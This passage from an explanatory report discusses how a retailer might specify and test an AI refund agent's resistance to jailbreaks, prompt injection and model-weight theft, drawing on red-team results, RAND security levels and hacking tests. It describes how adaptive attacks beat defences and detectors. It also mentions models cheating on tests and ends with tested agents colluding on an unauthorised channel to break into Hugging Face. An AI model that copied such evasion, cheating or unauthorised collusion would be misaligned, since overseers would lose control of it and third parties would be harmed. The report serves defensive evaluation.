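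The newest models in Rabanser and colleagues' study include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later results give the objection more support. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on 226 questions about satellite images, asking each question three times. Claude Opus 5.5 gave both right and wrong answers to only 13 questions, while GPT-6 Luna, a much less accurate model, did so for 100. By the formula for outcome consistency, Opus scores about 0.95 and Luna about 0.61. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but that pattern may not hold for newer models.

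Accuracy is still a poor guide to consistency among the leading models. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got about 87% of its answers right and GPT-6.1 Sol about 84%, but Sonnet gave mixed answers on 28 questions and Sol on 11. A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose Sonnet, even for a job where repeatable answers mattered more than a few extra right ones.

In 2025, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* argued that models did well on graduate-level problems but still made mistakes on elementary ones, and that larger models didn't seem to be closing this gap. The best scores on Humanity's First Exam suggest this view was too pessimistic. But strong models still differ a good deal. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of the exam's families, and GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4%.

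Rabanser and colleagues suspect, but can't confirm, that AI companies deliberately trained their models for better calibration and rule-following, the two properties that improved most. If so, the companies may have to train deliberately for consistency too.

A lower failure rate may not mean less harm. If an update cuts the refund agent's failure rate to a tenth and the retailer gives it ten times as many requests, the number of failures stays the same. Each failure can also do more harm. AISI warns that more capable models could cheat in ways that are more damaging and harder to detect, even if they cheat no more often, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

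## Specifying and testing resistance to hostile inputs

Most of the tests so far sample requests in the proportions that customers send them, but a fraudster tries one story, sees how the agent responds, and changes the story. To test resistance to hostile inputs, the retailer therefore needs a red team, a group of people or programs that play the attacker.

A jailbreak comes from the customer, but a prompt injection can come from anything the agent reads, such as an uploaded receipt, a product review or a courier's tracking page. The customer may be a victim of the injection, and the retailer may never learn who wrote it. A test that covers only the chat window would miss these attacks.

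The requirement also has to define a successful attack. SecurityWeek describes a dispute over whether a researcher had jailbroken Claude Fable 5. Anthropic examined the researcher's examples and concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. The retailer can avoid such disputes by defining success as something it can check in its records, such as a refund of more than £100 that the order and the refund policy don't support.

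### Why a success rate needs an attempt count

An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed. The formula for a run of clean tests also gives the chance that a series of independent attacks will all fail. If each attack has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in ten attempts, 63% in 100, and more than 99% in 500. An agent with a 1% attack success rate is therefore fairly safe from someone who can try only once, but not from a customer who can open unlimited conversations.

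Real attack attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong prompt injections. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for 100. The attacks probably work easily in some situations and hardly ever in others, so extra attempts add little once the attacks have succeeded in the weak situations. Testers can't calculate the success rate for 100 attempts from the rate for one, so they have to measure it.

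An attack success rate also depends on what is being counted. Digital Applied (2026) cites the system card for Claude Fable 5, the document in which the developer describes its tests of the model. In coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, adaptive prompt injections had a success rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. If 0.41% is the share of single attempts that succeed, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts succeeded, the model is far more resistant, so a buyer should ask the vendor which measure it is reporting.

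### Expert hours and unclaimed rewards

Testers can also count the hours experts need to find a working attack. This is closer to the measure of effort Littlewood and colleagues wanted in 1993.

For the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for universal jailbreaks involving biological misuse. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a wide range of harmful requests. The experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier system, because a publicly known method worked, and more than 7 hours to develop a new method for the later one. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

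This is encouraging, but each figure comes from one search. If an expert is equally likely to succeed in any hour of trying, a single search that took 7 hours gives a 95% confidence interval for the average time to success of about 2 hours to about 280. A buyer who wants a dependable figure needs several teams to search separately.

The time a jailbreak takes also depends on the type of harm. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* compares 5 hours for biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. He leads the UK AI Security Institute's red team, which more recently got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. A vendor's figure for biological weapons therefore shows very little about resistance to refund fraud. The retailer also can't assume that a more capable model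 is harder to trick. In one competition, models' scores on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack, and the institute thinks that developers' effort matters more.

Government testers often have more help than a criminal would. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a joint project in which the British testers could use prototypes of the safeguards, models without some of their guardrails, and the safety monitors' reasoning. An outsider would probably need longer to find a jailbreak. But in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so earlier counts of the hours people needed without such a tool may now be too high.

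Effort can also be measured in money. The research nonprofit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and ran them against four leading models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as chemical weapons. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) puts the cost of finding one at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so FAR.AI put the cost for those two models above $14,200.

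That minimum is less certain than it seems. By the trial formula, an unsuccessful search shows with 95% confidence only that the average cost of a successful one is at least about a third of the money spent, or roughly $4,700. The figure also applies only to attackers who use the same public techniques. Penligent, a security company, writes that the British institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 was launched, some of them within hours. OpenAI blocked those attacks before the release, which may partly explain FAR.AI's result, but the institute expected more red-teaming to uncover similar ones. FAR.AI describes its standard as a minimum and says that meeting it doesn't make a model secure.

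A third kind of evidence comes from bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. If the retailer offers £20,000 for a working attack and nobody claims it in six months, this suggests that finding one would take the people who tried more than £20,000 worth of work, but only if enough capable people tried and none of them could earn more by using or selling the attack. A bounty that nobody had heard of could go unclaimed even if the agent were easy to fool. The retailer should therefore record the size of the reward, how many people took part and for how long.

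### Why fixed attacks overstate resistance

The easiest way to test a defence is to replay old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared this with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes tactics to suit the defence. Adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 published defences it tested more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

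The automated attacks worked in a loop in which a program proposed attempts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best ones to produce the next batch. More than 500 human attackers also took part in an online competition.

Two of the defences were meant to keep the model's attention on the user's request. One marked which text to trust, and the other repeated the request after the untrusted text. A standard set of attacks against agents had success rates as low as 1% against these defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. For a model trained to resist injected instructions, the adaptive search raised the attack success rate from 2% to 96%. Nasr and colleagues also tested four separate detectors that screen text for attacks. Three missed more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth missed 71%.

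Knowing how a defence works also helps an attacker. One defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. The search beat this defence 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know the design, and 95% of the time when the attacker did. A red team should therefore get a full description of the defences, since a determined attacker may eventually work them out.

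Testing also requires human attackers. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and didn't study the minimum needed to beat each defence. Their results show that the defences can be beaten, but don't show that they are useless. A detector still stops some unskilled attackers, so it could be worth having for a retailer whose fraudsters mostly copy tricks from the internet.

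Fixed attacks can also exaggerate progress from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the fixed jailbreak tests in Astra's system card used attacks written to beat OpenAI's earlier models, so those models were bound to look worse. The company partly allowed for this by taking half the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used in training. It also ran tests in which the attacker could respond to the model's answers, and counted the model as successful only if it resisted every attempt.

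### Classifiers and honest users

Companies can reduce jailbreaks by adding classifiers, separate models that check prompts and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the classifiers the company introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company's own standard required the model to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" certain dangerous capabilities. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

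To train the classifiers, Anthropic described three kinds of use: forbidden, clearly acceptable, and possibly acceptable but related to the danger. It generated artificial conversations of each kind and trained language models to tell them apart. The main aim was to stop universal jailbreaks that an attacker could keep using, not to block every dangerous fact, because Anthropic's advisers thought that most of the risk came from help over a long period.

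Anthropic supplements the classifiers with slower monitors that review conversations afterwards and a bounty programme that pays invited researchers to find universal jailbreaks. This programme and other red-teaming found a few potentially effective ones, which Anthropic said it could fix. When someone finds a new jailbreak, the company aims to strengthen the classifiers within days to weeks, for example by having a language model write many variations of the attack and training a classifier on them. This method works best against attacks similar to the original. A retailer could reasonably put a deadline for fixes in its contract, because a successful attack can spread quickly.

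Classifiers can also refuse harmless requests, and they require extra computing. In 2025 Anthropic expected false refusals to affect only "a narrow range of traffic" and described the extra computing as "moderate", but a buyer can't test either claim without a number. As a rough guide, a classifier with a tenth of the main model's parameters adds about a tenth to the computing if it checks everything the main model reads and writes. A smaller classifier uses less computing but, as the results on time-lock puzzles suggest, may be unable to detect some attacks that the main model can interpret.

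Later releases came with more figures. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes blocked harmless requests. Some of the blocks were correct, so the rate of mistaken blocks must have been below 5%. Blocked users got an answer from a less capable model instead of a refusal, so a mistaken block did less harm.

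In November 2026, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. A more lenient classifier would also block fewer requests, so the drop is progress only if resistance to attack didn't fall. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. Organisations doing useful security or biomedical work can also apply for Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

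When attacks are rare, even a classifier with a low false refusal rate can block more honest requests than attacks. Suppose 1,000 of the retailer's million yearly requests are attacks, and a classifier catches 99% of them but blocks 0.5% of honest requests. It would block 990 attacks and about 5,000 honest requests, so about five in six of the requests it blocks would be honest.

### Prompt-injection results in 2026

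Developers now often report prompt-injection results by number of attempts. The table includes figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, and from the September system card for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model and test | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
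| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's 2026 attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's 2026 attacks | 15 | 8.5% |

The tests used different attacks, so the table can't be used to rank the two companies' models. But the two results for Opus 4.6 show how much an agent's environment affects its resistance to attack. It resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment but usually failed when it worked through a graphical interface, even with safeguards. The figure for the graphical interface was 78.6% without safeguards, so they helped but left most of the risk. If the refund agent can get tracking information from a courier's data feed, the retailer probably shouldn't let it browse the courier's website.

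The comparison between Astra and Sol used 1,810 attacks from two rounds of Gray Swan's arena in early 2026, months before Astra came out. The attackers had no chance to adapt to Astra, so the 8.5% success rate is probably lower than a skilled attacker could achieve with 15 attempts.

In OpenAI's own tests with an automated attacker, the share of indirect prompt injections that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the success rate per query fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. At the new rate, an attacker making 100 independent queries would still have a 19% chance of at least one success. OpenAI also used automated attacks to train the model, so an unfamiliar attacker might do better.

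None of these figures covers every weakness in a finished product. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two ordinary software flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. Its testers then combined the flaws with an attack on the AI model. OpenAI reports that the combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. A test of the model or the software alone would probably have missed this attack.

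### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks prompt injection may never go away. It contrasts the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types text into a form and a database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that training a model to prioritise instructions, or highlighting which text is data, only tries to add a distinction the technology doesn't have.

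The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it has powers its user lacks and that an attacker can manipulate it into misusing them. The centre recommends limiting the damage, and says that a language model may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is intolerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by Willison (2025), goes further and writes that no AI agent is secure against prompt injection. *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026) reports that OpenAI has moved away from treating prompt injection as a problem of filtering inputs and now compares it to the tricks that con artists use on employees.

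The opposing view is that ordinary software can enforce the separation even if the model can't. In one design, a model plans the task before it sees any untrusted material. A second model, with no access to tools, reads the receipt and fills in a form with the order number, date and amount. An ordinary program then carries out the plan and checks where each piece of information came from before using it. Instructions hidden in the receipt might produce a false date or amount, but they can't add a step to the plan or change who gets the money.

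This is much stronger than training a model to tell instructions from data. Nasr and colleagues broke a defence that relied on such training, and none of the 12 defences they tested used a program to enforce the separation in this way. But the guarantee covers only the actions that the program controls. It also assumes that the person making the request is honest, and a customer asking for a refund may be the attacker. The retailer would have to treat the customer's message as untrusted too, and give the agent a fixed plan: find the order, check the policy, then pay or refer the case to staff.

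A fixed plan makes an agent less flexible. Suppose a courier's page says that claims for damaged parcels need an extra form. An ordinary agent could read this and fill in the form, but an agent with a fixed plan would have to stop and ask for help. If this happened in 5% of the retailer's million requests and each case took staff 10 minutes, the retailer would need about five more full-time employees. A fixed plan would restrict a general assistant that deals with someone's email far more, because much of its job is to act on what it reads. According to The Record, the person behind one proposed solution admitted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

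The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the NCSC's claim is about language models, while the guarantee applies to a system built around one. The separation looks practical for a narrow job such as refunds, but nobody has removed the risk from a general assistant without also making it much less useful.

### A sample requirement

The retailer could write its requirement like this:

| Part | Requirement |
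|---|---|
| Attacker | Three people with professional experience of attacking language models. They have ordinary customer accounts, a full description of the defences, and control over the receipts and web pages in the test. They have no access to the model weights or the retailer's network. |
| Effort | 240 hours between them over two weeks, and £15,000 for AI tools and computing. |
| Successful attack | In a full copy of the live system, a refund of more than £100 that the order and policy don't support gets past both the agent and the automatic check. |
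| Permitted success rate | No successes in 60 scenarios, with up to 100 attempts in each. |
| False refusals | The defences wrongly block or delay no more than 8 of 3,000 genuine requests. |
| Retest | By 1 June 2027, and before any change to the model, instructions, tools or filters goes live. |

If the 60 scenarios are a fair sample of those that fraudsters would choose and no attack succeeds, the test shows with 95% confidence that this attacker would succeed within 100 attempts in fewer than 5% of such scenarios. Lowering that 5% bound to 1% would take 299 scenarios. Meeting the limit on false refusals would support a false-refusal rate below 0.5%, which could still affect up to about 5,000 customers a year. A language model on its own would probably fail the attack test, given how often human red teams succeed. The system has a better chance because the automatic check compares each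 payment with the order, even if the customer has manipulated the model.

The retest matters because newer models can be easier to attack. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying it changed how the two models handled high-risk requests after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". The biosecurity organisation SecureBio had access to GPT-6.2 Astra from 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its release. With the external classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, which previous models had refused. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only those versions would have missed the loss of one layer of protection.

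## Grading protection against intrusion and model theft

So far the attacker has only been able to send text to the agent. A more ambitious attacker could break into the network where the model runs and copy its weights. The thief could then use the copy without the owner's restrictions, and could practise attacks on it before trying them on the retailer's agent.

Stealing a model is far cheaper than making one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) gives a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimated cost of half a cent or less for producing 750 words with such a model. By then at least one leading model had leaked, and thieves have since stolen weights from Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses.

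Too few thefts are known to calculate a failure rate, so a requirement has to specify the attack to be withstood. RAND has two matching scales for this, one that grades attacks by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and one that grades protection by security level (SL1 to SL5). The retailer rents its model, so it would ask its vendor to reach one of these security levels.

### Five classes of attack

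RAND grades an operation by what it could achieve. A half-hearted attempt on a company by a skilled hacking group counts as OC2, but the same group could mount an OC3 operation against a target it cared about more.

| Class | Comparable staff | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No existing tools or access |
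| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, including spying and physical break-ins | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and phone interception |
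| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The steps between classes are uneven. The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. A vendor that describes its security as "nearly SL5" might therefore mean it could stop a $20 million operation or a $900 million one.

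OC3 includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have much less money and expertise than a criminal gang but already have access. RAND groups the two because a robust defence against either costs about the same. But the measures overlap only partly, so a company that could keep out every criminal gang but didn't guard against insiders wouldn't be at SL3.

### What the levels promise

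RAND defines a system at SL1 through SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" attacks of the matching class, OC1 through OC4, though at SL2 and SL4 this covers only "most" such attacks. The assurance is weaker still at SL5, which requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most OC5 operations.

RAND doesn't give a probability for "likely". It might mean, for example, that an SL4 system has a 90% chance of stopping each OC4 operation. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 such operations a year. If five of those operations targeted the same company and their outcomes were independent, there would be a 41% chance that at least one succeeded. A requirement should therefore specify how many operations the protection must withstand, and over what period.

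A grade should also specify where the protection applies. RAND considers five settings: training, research on the finished model, use within the company, use by the public over the internet, and use on a customer's own computers. A vendor could protect the weights well in its main data centre but badly on the machines researchers use to experiment with them.

### How RAND built the levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in information security, 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and two experts on insider threats. Using these interviews and a review of published cases, RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories that range from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. Most of these methods have worked in real attacks on other targets.

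The experts then helped to score how feasible each route was for each class of attack. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, a score of 2 means 20% to 40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 protection. Success means making useful progress towards the weights, though the attacker might still be far from copying them.

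Based on these scores, a protective measure against a particular route goes into the lowest level whose matching attack scores more than 1 for that route.

| Attack route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Measures start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
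| Reading data from signals that equipment gives off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

Applying the rule to all the published scores gives 10 routes to defend at SL1, 15 at SL2, 29 at SL3, 37 at SL4 and all 38 at SL5. By this count, the biggest increase is from SL2 to SL3, where a company must first defend against bribery, extortion and wiretaps. RAND used the rule as a starting point and adjusted the lists after further rounds with the experts.

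The cut-off is fairly lenient. The rule doesn't call for a measure against a route that scores 1, even though such a route can still work nearly one time in five. Nine routes score 1 for OC3, so an SL3 company may have no specific defence against them. If five of these each had a 15% chance of working, an attacker who tried all five would make progress on at least one 56% of the time. SL3's general layers of protection might then stop the attacker there.

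The scores are also less precise than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave ranges or opinions instead of scores, so RAND describes each figure as a "center of mass" of expert opinion. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and attackers up to OC3, but disagreed about spying, physical attacks and what states can do. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough to stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL1 and SL2 therefore have much firmer support than SL4 and SL5.

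### Stored weights at each level

The file that holds the weights shows how the requirements build up, since each level includes all the measures below it.

At SL1, the company keeps the model weights on its own systems, encrypts them as best it can, and controls and logs access, but an employee could still have a copy on a laptop. At SL2, the weights must stay on servers, a dedicated system manages the encryption keys, and the company tracks every copy on its network. Some companies may not have met SL2. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Thiergart says that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

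SL3 requires protection against dishonest staff. The company manages all the storage centrally, on dedicated devices. Authorised researchers can work with the model only through software that makes the weights hard to copy. Some of the experts insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access, while others thought such a limit was unnecessary or unworkable.

At SL4, the company assumes that a state may have compromised any of its software, so it moves the critical protections into hardware. It isolates the storage, shields it against eavesdropping, and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. Where possible, it also uses confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory even while a processor is working on it.

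Limiting how fast data can leave the hardware works because model weights are much larger than text. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabyte a second, which is enough to send roughly 170,000 words of answers every second. A thief who took over the whole connection would need 23 days to copy the weights, which gives the company time to notice. But a service 100 times as busy would need a limit of 100 megabytes a second, which would allow the theft in less than six hours. This may be why the experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought they would harm legitimate use without stopping thieves.

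At SL5, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection, except where the company needs them to serve customers. Rules on moving data prevent even approved staff from taking large amounts out of the room. The company adds noise and delays to hide the signals computers give off, and it formally verifies the key hardware.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The number of layers matters less than whether they can fail together, as with the retailer's checks on refunds. If one administrator can switch off all eight layers, they give little protection against that administrator.

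### Two older scales

IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, also uses the labels SL1 to SL4 for security levels based on the type of attacker, from someone who causes a breach by accident to a highly motivated group with specialist skills and extensive resources. Anyone writing a contract that requires "SL3" therefore has to specify which scale applies.

The industrial standard distinguishes the security level a site needs, the level its equipment could support and the level it has achieved. Buyers of AI systems would benefit from the same distinction, because a vendor can own equipment good enough for SL3 and configure it badly.

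FIPS 140-3, an American standard for the devices and programs that handle encryption keys, grades the product itself on four levels. At level 2 a device must show signs of tampering if someone has interfered with it, and at level 3 it must also erase its keys if someone opens the cover. Accredited laboratories can test each product because it is small and has a clear boundary. An AI company with thousands of employees and several data centres is much harder to certify. RAND says its own lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

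### SL5 and the know-how behind a model

In 2024 RAND judged that no company could reach SL5, because some of the necessary equipment didn't exist. A first version of a standard for SL5 data centres appeared in May 2026. To keep SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, it concentrates on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and training an organisation to run them. The drafters argue that builders have to start now because they can't add these features quickly later.

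RAND expects that companies will need help from national security agencies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights, proposes a national programme to reach that level. Nevo also argues that AI will strengthen less well-funded attackers as well as states.

Even perfect protection for a model's weights would not protect the knowledge of how to produce them. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's scale to training methods and design know-how. They report that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods were two years ahead would need about an eighth of its rival's computing to reach the same performance, and theft of those methods could eliminate that advantage.

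This know-how is harder to contain because it can be very small. Limiting how much data leaves a building doesn't stop a researcher from explaining an idea at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack routes, most of which also apply to weights. Six are new, including drawing secrets out of staff in conversation, recruiting former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The 20 experts they consulted considered several routes feasible even for an OC1 attacker, mainly because defenders make mistakes with passwords and settings.

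The five insight security levels match the same five classes of attack. Their main principle is to divide information so that few people know the whole of an important method. A company might choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how. The higher levels could mean isolated offices and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, which would make the research harder.

### What AI developers have promised

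In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptably low. It dropped this approach in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

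| What a model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommended security for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its existing protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses of the model | Roughly SL4 |
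| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, including in AI | Run ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development and use AI to look for threats in the logs | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation in the first row, but says it can't commit to following the recommendations regardless of what other companies do.

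Defenders of this position argue that one careful company can't make the world much safer if its rivals are careless. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each independently has a 30% chance of having its weights stolen. The chance that at least one model is stolen is 83%. If one company cuts its own risk to 5%, that chance falls only to 77%. If all five do, it falls to 23%. The careful company also pays for the extra security and may fall behind. Anthropic argues that if responsible developers paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

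But this calculation assumes that a thief would be equally happy with any of the five models. If one company's model is well ahead of the rest, stealing it does harm that stealing a rival's model couldn't. Anthropic partly accepts this. It promises that if it has clear evidence that it leads with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

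The new policy is also less useful as a requirement because it is harder to violate. A company can miss a deadline for reaching SL4, but if it promises only ambitious research, it can claim success without becoming any more secure against theft. Anthropic calls the targets in its safety roadmap public goals rather than hard commitments, and grades its own progress towards them. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, but outside review is compulsory only in certain cases, such as when a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information.

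Other developers also tie security to what their models can do. In 2025 Google DeepMind recommended roughly SL2 security for models that could seriously help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and roughly SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI has a "Critical" grade for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. When early tests couldn't rule out this grade for Astra, the company said it had strengthened its security controls and safeguard testing so that they were appropriate for such a model. Buyers can't tell from the word "appropriate" what kind of attacker the controls should stop, as they could from a stated level on RAND's scale.

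### When the attacker is an AI system

RAND's classes describe people, but AI systems can now do much of a hacker's work. The UK AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute expected no model released in 2026 to succeed against it. In December 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

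The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to obtain the secret that gives administrators control of the research department's Windows computers. They devised new techniques and built their own tools to do this. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which implies with 95% confidence that it would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions.

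Those conditions helped the attacker. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automatic protection on its computers but no people or AI systems watching for intruders. One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems that the designers had meant to shield. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute as saying that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise".

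These results don't show that AI can defeat any of RAND's levels. Even the list for SL1 includes a basic ability to respond to incidents, which the test network lacked. The NCSC likewise warned against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It still advised organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

The cost is a bigger problem for the scale. An OC1 attacker has up to $1,000 and several days, enough for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra, one after another. Such an attack should not be classed as OC1, however, because RAND defines each class by what people of a certain skill could do. An attack that matches the work of ten experienced professionals is OC3 even if it costs $168. On this reading, SL3 means the same as before, but many more people can mount the attacks it has to stop.

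The lists of measures are more likely to become outdated, because they depend on feasibility scores from 2024. RAND gave amateurs a score of 1 for finding an unknown software flaw. If AI has raised that score to 2, RAND's rule would move some measures from SL2 down to SL1. A vendor that follows the 2024 lists may therefore implement every measure listed for a level and still be unable to stop the attackers that level describes.

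Companies that sell access to leading models can refuse to help hackers, but nobody can enforce that refusal once a model's weights are public. On an earlier, easier 32-step test network, open-weight models were about seven months behind the best closed ones, according to The Decoder. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that the institute thinks open-weight models could match the new results in 2027.

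Progress has been fast. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete that easier network, and it succeeded in only 3 of AISI's 10 attempts. Models still fail against harder targets in some tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones. None of these tests measured how well AI could get past the guards, staff vetting and isolated networks that the higher security levels also include.

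### AI systems as insiders

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a very difficult hacking test and meant them to work separately, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on a message board that nobody had authorised, and around 700 then took part in the break-in. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

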